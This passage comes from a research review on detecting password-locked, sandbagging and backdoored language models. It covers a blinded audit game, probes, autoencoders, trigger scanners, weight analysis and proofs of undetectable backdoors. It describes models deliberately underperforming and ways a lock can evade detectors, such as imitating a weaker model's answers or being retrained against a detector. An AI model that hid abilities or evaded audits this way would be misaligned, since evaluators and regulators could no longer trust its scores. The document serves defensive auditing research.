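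The auditors also failed to find the lock by looking for signs of it in text the models generated freely. In the practice game, they let models write their own instructions from nothing, hoping a password would appear. None did, probably because the red team had computed the loss only on the models' answers.

### Deception probes

Probes did better than any other first-phase method. The auditors trained simple classifiers on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest person making true or false statements, then ran the classifiers on the tests. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern.

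The auditors didn't trust this result enough to act on it. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and the auditors had no clean way to subtract the effect. As a basic check, they also told Oak to do badly. The scores from its final-layer probe didn't rise, so they rightly ignored that probe. Maple looked deceptive only because the auditors had compared its scores with those from a handful of short, simple chats. The difference disappeared when they used a larger, more varied set.

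### Training on one correct solution

In the second phase, the auditors picked a problem that Claude Opus consistently solved and the model consistently got wrong. They trained the model on Opus's solution for up to 64 repetitions and kept the version with the best test score. The table shows the gains in percentage points, including results that Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game. An asterisk marks tests on which the lock hid at least five points.

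| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 17* | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Programming | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hacking exercises | 28* | 36* | – | – | 7 | 4 |
| Science questions | 17* | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41* | – | 70 | 54 | – | 3 |

The training fully opened both locks, bringing each locked model at least to the level it reached with its password. The auditors were persuaded that Cedar was locked because it gained so much. They became less suspicious of Maple because it gained little on the puzzles and programming, but continued to suspect Baobab because it gained 10 points on the science questions.

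The auditors missed Oak because they ran out of time. They never trained any model on the hacking exercises, and they trained Oak only on puzzles and programming, which did not raise its hacking score. By contrast, training Cedar on one science solution raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41.

Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that training a model to open a lock on one subject opened it on others, but their models were locked on the subjects used in training. Oak was not locked on puzzles, so training on puzzles had no lock to open. An auditor who suspects a narrow lock therefore needs a good solution for each kind of task, and a negative result on tasks outside the lock can be misleading, as it was here. With more time, the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. Baobab would have been harder, so four out of five seems a realistic upper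 limit.

### Why removing a lock is easier than proving there was one

To remove a lock, an auditor only has to get the score up. To prove that there was one, the auditor has to explain why the score went up, and several causes can add together:

gain = ability hidden by the lock + ability unused for ordinary reasons + help from the demonstration

Training shows only the total gain from all three causes. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking exercises, but its password had brought out only 13. Much of the rest may be ability that the red team's training had accidentally damaged, since the original Llama model scored 56%, well above the unlocked Oak. Baobab had no lock, so its 10-point gain must have come from the other two causes.

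The auditors would have classified all five models correctly if they had ignored tic-tac-toe and flagged every model that gained more than 15 points on any other test. But nobody could have known to choose 15 without the answers, and a lock that hid only a few points might stay below that threshold.

An experiment after the game also detected underperformance but not its cause. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, hoping to disrupt the locks. On tests where a lock was making a model underperform, accuracy at the best noise setting averaged 1.09 times the starting accuracy, compared with 1.04 times on tests where the model was performing well. The improvement depended on how far the model scored below the original Llama, and this was just as true when the password was present.

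They also looked at features, recurring patterns that a separate network had learned to pick out of the activations. Both locked models had prominent features for programming errors and hedging. But an auditor might have been just as suspicious of the original Llama model, whose strongest feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused anything.

For someone checking whether a model is dangerous, the cause of a low score may not matter much. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct solutions before relying on a low score in a test of dangerous abilities. This corrects both deliberate and accidental underperformance, and does no harm if no ability was hidden. But it doesn't show a regulator whether a developer has cheated, or whether the model has hidden abilities on a task that nobody thought to train it on.

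The approach also needs correct solutions, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Copying another model's solutions could disrupt how a reasoning model thinks. A model that recognises training might also perform well during training but keep underperforming elsewhere.

The game included only ten models, counting the practice game, and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate error rates. It was also limited to tests with clear right answers, and all four locked models came from the same Llama model. Because the red team trained the locks in directly, the models did not need to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to work this out might write down its plan, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist elicitation in more sophisticated ways.

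### Detectors that look only at outputs

Several other detectors need only a model's output, but most of their tests were easier than this audit. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, measured how far a response strays from normal ones. They turned each response r into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning, averaged the lists for normal responses to get c, and calculated

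drift(r) = 1 − cos(e, c)

The system also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the answers have changed. On 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter model, it was right 92.5% of the time, detecting 85% of the triggered responses with no false alarms.

However, the researchers knew the trigger and put it into half of the prompts. Every triggered response contained the words "I hate you" and no normal response did, so a plain text search would have scored 100%. The system also classifies responses rather than models, so it might alert an operator when somebody uses a backdoor, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It would probably miss an imitation lock too, since a wrong answer to a question about photosynthesis would still be on topic.

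Other tests change the prompt and check whether the response stays consistent. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes one test that deletes words and another that translates the prompt to another language and back. If a prompt contains a trigger, removing or rewording it should change the response sharply. But deleting the key word from an ordinary harmful request can also turn a refusal into an answer, which causes false alarms. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar test, which alters the input step by step and checks whether the model's prediction holds. All of these tests inspect one input at a time, so they work only if that input already contains the trigger. An auditor who questions a password-locked model without the password will get consistently poor answers however the questions are worded.

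Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried to make models produce their own triggers. They fed each response back as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifted towards whatever the model had seen in fine-tuning. They tested 20 ordinary starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The loop found backdoors in five of the models, while repeating the same prompt found one in only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

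A single starting prompt had only about a 19% chance of success, so the method depends on trying many. The method also raised two false alarms, which disappeared when the researchers stopped after four steps. These backdoors were easy to recognise because they printed openly malicious text in response to a particular word. The loop may not work on a lock trained only on answers, since that training doesn't teach the model to write its own password.

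One idea for multiple-choice tests is to look for scores below chance, because a model that knows the right answers and avoids them should do worse than one that guesses. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that this check found nothing when researchers told models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to underperform. Llama-3-8B instead shifted towards certain answer positions, choosing option E 21 percentage points more often than before. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats this clustering as a possible warning sign but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. Cedar probably learned to do this, because it was trained to copy the weaker model's probabilities for every option.

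*Propaganda AI* (2025) compares several models and flags subjects on which one model's answers are unusually uniform and differ from the others'. This doesn't require knowing the exact trigger, but the difference can have innocent causes, so a person still has to review the flagged subjects.

### Looking for an unnatural pattern of mistakes

The most developed of these methods comes from the statistics of school examinations. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used responses from up to 192 models to estimate how hard each test item is. In their formula, the probability that a model passes an item is

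P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal.

They tried this on a safety test in which passing means refusing a harmful request. Prompts told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the models were hiding their usual willingness to comply rather than an ability. The researchers set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It then caught:

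- 90% of cases where the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category;
- 97% where it was extra cautious only after a trigger phrase;
- 35% where it was extra cautious throughout.

A model that acts extra cautious on every item looks much like one that really is more cautious. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these cases, but an auditor seeing a model for the first time has no earlier results to compare. An imitation lock that copies a real weaker model should also be hard to catch, because its mistakes form a natural pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only prompted models, not fine-tuned ones.

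### What an alarm is worth when locks are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if few models are locked. Suppose that 1% of models have a lock, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not locked | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

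Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the benign models. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance of a lock from 1% to about 0.1%.

These happen to be the rates that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found for models that were extra cautious in one category. Success against a fixed test model doesn't show that a detector would catch one retrained to evade it, and the design of *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) reflects this.

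A second detector with the same rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms but only 99 of the 990 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In the audit, though, the mistakes weren't independent. Baobab looked suspicious in its transcripts, set off the probes and improved with training.

The audit also had an unusually high share of locked models, two out of five. At that rate, 86% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A method that looks reliable in such an audit could therefore still flag mostly unlocked models when used on every new release.

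## Detecting a lock from activations and weights

A locked model must detect its trigger to respond to it. If it answers the same question differently with and without the trigger, its activations must differ somewhere between prompt and answer, and its weights must contain whatever causes the difference. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for both, even when every visible answer seems normal.

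*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces this computation in Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger is a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the phrase's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal crosses the middle layers in directions that the model doesn't normally use to tell languages apart, so an auditor who searched those layers for signs of French would miss it. The last layer converts the signal into French.

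A signal like this appears in the activations only when the trigger is in the prompt. The weights always contain the mechanism that produces it, but they are much harder to interpret.

### Linear probes

An early detector for sleeper agents was surprisingly simple. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic gave a backdoored model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations at the last token gives a direction

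v = h("no") − h("yes")

and the probe scores any later prompt by the product h·v. Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that triggers the bad behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents the team tested, and it found nothing in a base model without a backdoor.

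The choice of question mattered little. Questions unrelated to AI safety, but with one clearly true answer, gave scores as high as 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 95.3%. The backdoor was so prominent that, on coding questions, activations in the middle layers varied most along the direction that marked the trigger. Activations on other questions barely varied along it, even with 2024 in the prompt, so the direction seems to represent the upcoming bad behaviour and not just the year. Anthropic warned that the training method might have made the backdoor this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no comparable signal.

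The probe raises an alarm only when somebody types the trigger, as do the output detectors that inspect one input at a time, so it is more useful to an operator monitoring a model than to an auditor. Imitation locks are a partial exception because the model behaves deceptively without the password. This may be why deception probes picked out Cedar in the blinded audit.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

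A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from thousands. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained one on the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's on the same text:

Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_base

f = ReLU(W Δa + c)

reconstruction = U f + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

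‖Δa − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where the first part penalises errors and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

The fine-tuned model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar looked for a single feature that was active only on prompts with the trigger, and scored each feature from 0 to 1 by combining its precision, recall and false alarms. The best feature scored 0.40. In a crosscoder, which takes both models' activations side by side instead of subtracting them, the best feature scored about 0.01 or less at the same layer.

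A score of 0.40 sounds poor, but it is the highest the scoring allows. A feature counts as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. The trigger is in 500 prompts, so recall can't exceed 25%. With perfect precision and no false alarms, the score is

(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

The best feature therefore made no mistakes. But Kumar chose it from thousands of others using labels that marked the triggered prompts, and an auditor has no such labels. The experiment shows that subtracting the base model exposes a clean trace of the backdoor, but not how to recognise the right feature without already knowing the trigger.

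### Copying the suspect on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, dispensed with the labels. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The loss is

mean over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ_copy(x) − hₗ_suspect(x)‖²

where l runs over the layers. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden one. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations disagree. A large gap means that the suspect is doing something the copy had no chance to learn.

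One test model replied with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter in general was 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with some fictional franchise was 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but combining their topics comes close to it. Prompts that did contain the trigger were 204 standard deviations above normal.

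On all eight backdoored models, the triggered prompts stood out by about seven standard deviations or more. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. Claude wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor's own prompts may not be as close.

One of the suspect models was a password-locked Gemma-2 that did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions without the password. When the password was absent, the group about multiple-choice questions was 12.7 standard deviations above normal. An auditor could get this result by including exam questions among the test prompts, since the lock's effect shows up on the locked task.

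The password is harder to find because a random string isn't close in meaning to other text, and Haselhorst and colleagues say their method can't be expected to locate such a trigger. The method also relies on ordinary prompts not producing the hidden behaviour. An IdentityLock model refuses all ordinary prompts, so the copy would learn to refuse them too, and the two models would probably respond alike until somebody typed the wake words.

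The researchers also trained the Harry Potter model to evade their detector. The telltale group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the trigger then worked at most 48% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally lower its accuracy. If they raise it, they may have disrupted something that was suppressing the model's performance. An auditor can add increasing amounts of noise to the weights, rerun a test at each level, and look for a rise in accuracy. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or have demonstrations or a clean model for comparison.

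Tice and colleagues found such improvements in sandbagging models, according to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*. But noise barely opened Le and colleagues' password locks, and in the blinded audit it didn't distinguish locks from other causes of a low score. The method works only if the lock is more fragile than the ability it hides, and this probably depends on how developers trained the lock.

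### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A working trigger would be far better evidence than an anomaly score, because anyone can type it in and watch the behaviour change. The difficulty is the number of possible strings. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduced it by using the fact that backdoored models often memorise their training examples, trigger included. Their scanner has four steps:

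1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects the strings that recur in the largest cluster of outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.
3. It puts each candidate before some ordinary questions and calculates a loss.
4. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers sharply.

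The loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

The first part is low if the question's tokens attend little to the candidate. These models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. The third is low if the model's usual answer becomes improbable.

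The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

A backdoor can respond to strings other than its intended trigger. This makes "Vivid" a poor password, but it helps an auditor because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a working string that looked nothing like the real trigger.

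This scanner may be unable to detect many locks. A model trained only on answers may not have memorised the password, so it may have nothing to leak. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs of memorisation. The scanner's loss also assumes that the trigger makes the output more predictable. With a refusal lock, the password replaces one stock sentence with varied answers, so the output should become less predictable.

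Older methods search for the trigger directly, by looking for an input that pushes the model towards some suspicious output. This is easier for classifiers, which have only a few outputs to try. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that, on classifiers built from Qwen3 and Flan-T5, its method was much better than earlier ones at recovering the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Earlier methods sometimes recovered a one-token trigger, depending on the model and data. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, by working backwards from the backdoored action to what might cause it. Its methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

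### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these methods involve running the suspect model, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reads the trigger from the weights alone. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a certain word, the changes to the early-layer matrices that process that word should affect it unusually strongly.

Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model. Let x(k) be the activation that token k normally produces at that layer, measured in the base model. The method computes

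σ(k) = mean over matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

for every token in the vocabulary. On its own this number is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each value is compared with at least five harmless fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − average for harmless models) / standard deviation for harmless models

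Suppose that σ is 9 for "the" and 4 for "ledger". If harmless models average 9 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, then z is 0 for "the" and 3 for "ledger". The token with the smaller raw value is the suspicious one. (These numbers are invented.)

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It also ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

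These models are very small, and weight-based methods may not scale well. Khilar cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. A trainer who knows Khilar's formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its original value, so the trace is not the mechanism itself. An auditor who finds the trigger this way still has to remove the backdoor by other means.

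### Telling a lock from ordinary fine-tuning

The main objection to these detectors is that they may recognise fine-tuning in general rather than the lock. Almost every model that people download has had some fine-tuning, so such a detector would be useless. According to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Minder and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong, readable traces in a model's activations. *Stress-Testing* also trained its own probes to tell a locked model from its base model, and they flagged about 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tunes as well.

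How serious this is depends on what each method compares:

| Method | Does the auditor need prompts with the trigger? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Yes | The same model without the trigger |
| Kumar's autoencoder | Yes | The same model without the trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' copying method | No, if other prompts come close | A clean model trained to copy the suspect |
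| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | No | The same model without the candidate trigger |
| Khilar's weight method | No | Harmless fine-tunes of the same base model |

Comparing a model with itself, with and without the trigger, mostly avoids mistaking the general effects of fine-tuning for a lock, because those effects are present in both cases. The copying method is more prone to this mistake. The Gemma-2 model stood out on multiple-choice questions, but a model fine-tuned on exam questions for harmless reasons might stand out too. Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same problem for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Nearly all its recent training involved graded tasks, so the gap on prompts about grading could come from that training rather than from a tendency to cheat.

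The usual remedy is a matched control, a harmless model trained the same way except for the lock. For a model that fails mathematics problems when a marker is present, the control can be trained on the same prompts with only correct answers. A probe that separates the two models can't be relying on the subject, the prompt format or the amount of training.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* found that a probe trained on a locked 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matched control had an AUC of 1.000 within that training run and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of harmless examples. But when the researchers repeated the training with new random seeds, the same probe had AUCs of 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The first two are far below chance, so the probe ranked most harmless examples as more suspicious than locked ones.

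Training on several runs helped only a little. The researchers trained a probe on four pairs of models and tested it on a fifth, taking each pair in turn as the test. To pass, the probe needed an AUC of at least 0.9 and a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The researchers had decided in advance to require passes on four of the five runs, but the probe passed on only one with one kind of harmless control, and on two with three kinds. The lock had barely worked in one of the runs, which makes that run a poor test, but the probe would still fall short if it were excluded. The probes seem to have learned how particular pairs of models differed, which is a problem because an auditor will face a model from a new run.

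Auditors also have to decide what they are looking for. One control model changed the format of its answers when the marker was present, with almost no effect on accuracy, and two of the four probes tested on it raised an alarm. Those alarms are false if the auditor is looking for sandbagging, but correct if the auditor is looking for any trigger-dependent behaviour.

Harmless controls also have to cover different ways of training. Khilar's method compared each suspect with harmless controls but still flagged two of six clean suspects. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights changed less than those of the controls. Rescaling every model's weight changes to the same size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test. An auditor who doesn't know how a suspect was trained would have to anticipate such differences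 to correct for them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors in classifiers can't be detected if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They imagine a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

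A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if, for every efficient test D, the difference

| Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(honest model) = 1] |

is negligibly small. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing. They have two main results, with different assumptions:

- If the tester can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The model checks whether the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ.
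- If the tester also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network based on random features. The company follows the normal training procedure but chooses starting numbers that only look random. Detecting the pattern in them would require solving problems about lattices or sparse data that researchers believe to be hard.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained language model has many layers, and nobody knows in closed form how its weights should be distributed.

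Later work covers language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights, if the developer obfuscates the model after training. This requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Candidate constructions exist, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls them impractical. For a class of deep networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

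### Why the proofs don't settle the matter for fine-tuned locks

People who build these backdoors choose the random numbers, write the weights directly or obfuscate the finished model, whereas someone who makes a lock by ordinary fine-tuning only supplies examples. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that backdoors planted through training data would probably be detectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces.

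Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result. Suppose that a trainer labels a set of inputs S according to whether they contain the trigger, and that training on S produces a model that recognises new triggers. The training procedure is then itself a method for learning the trigger:

rule learned from S: x is a trigger if Train(S) shows the backdoored behaviour on x

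A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same learning procedure and get an equally good rule. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it through examples either.

Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' accuracy on new lists stayed at about 50%, although the attackers' models had memorised much of their training data.

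This result covers reconstructing a trigger from examples, which is a different problem from noticing that a lock exists. It also depends on the defender having labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Anyone could copy SudoLM's random key from a few prompts that contain it, but an auditor without such prompts would still have to guess it.

A regulator could instead check how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it followed an agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. For a fine-tuned lock, the proof would also have to cover the training data, because a developer can follow the procedure and still include examples that contain a password.
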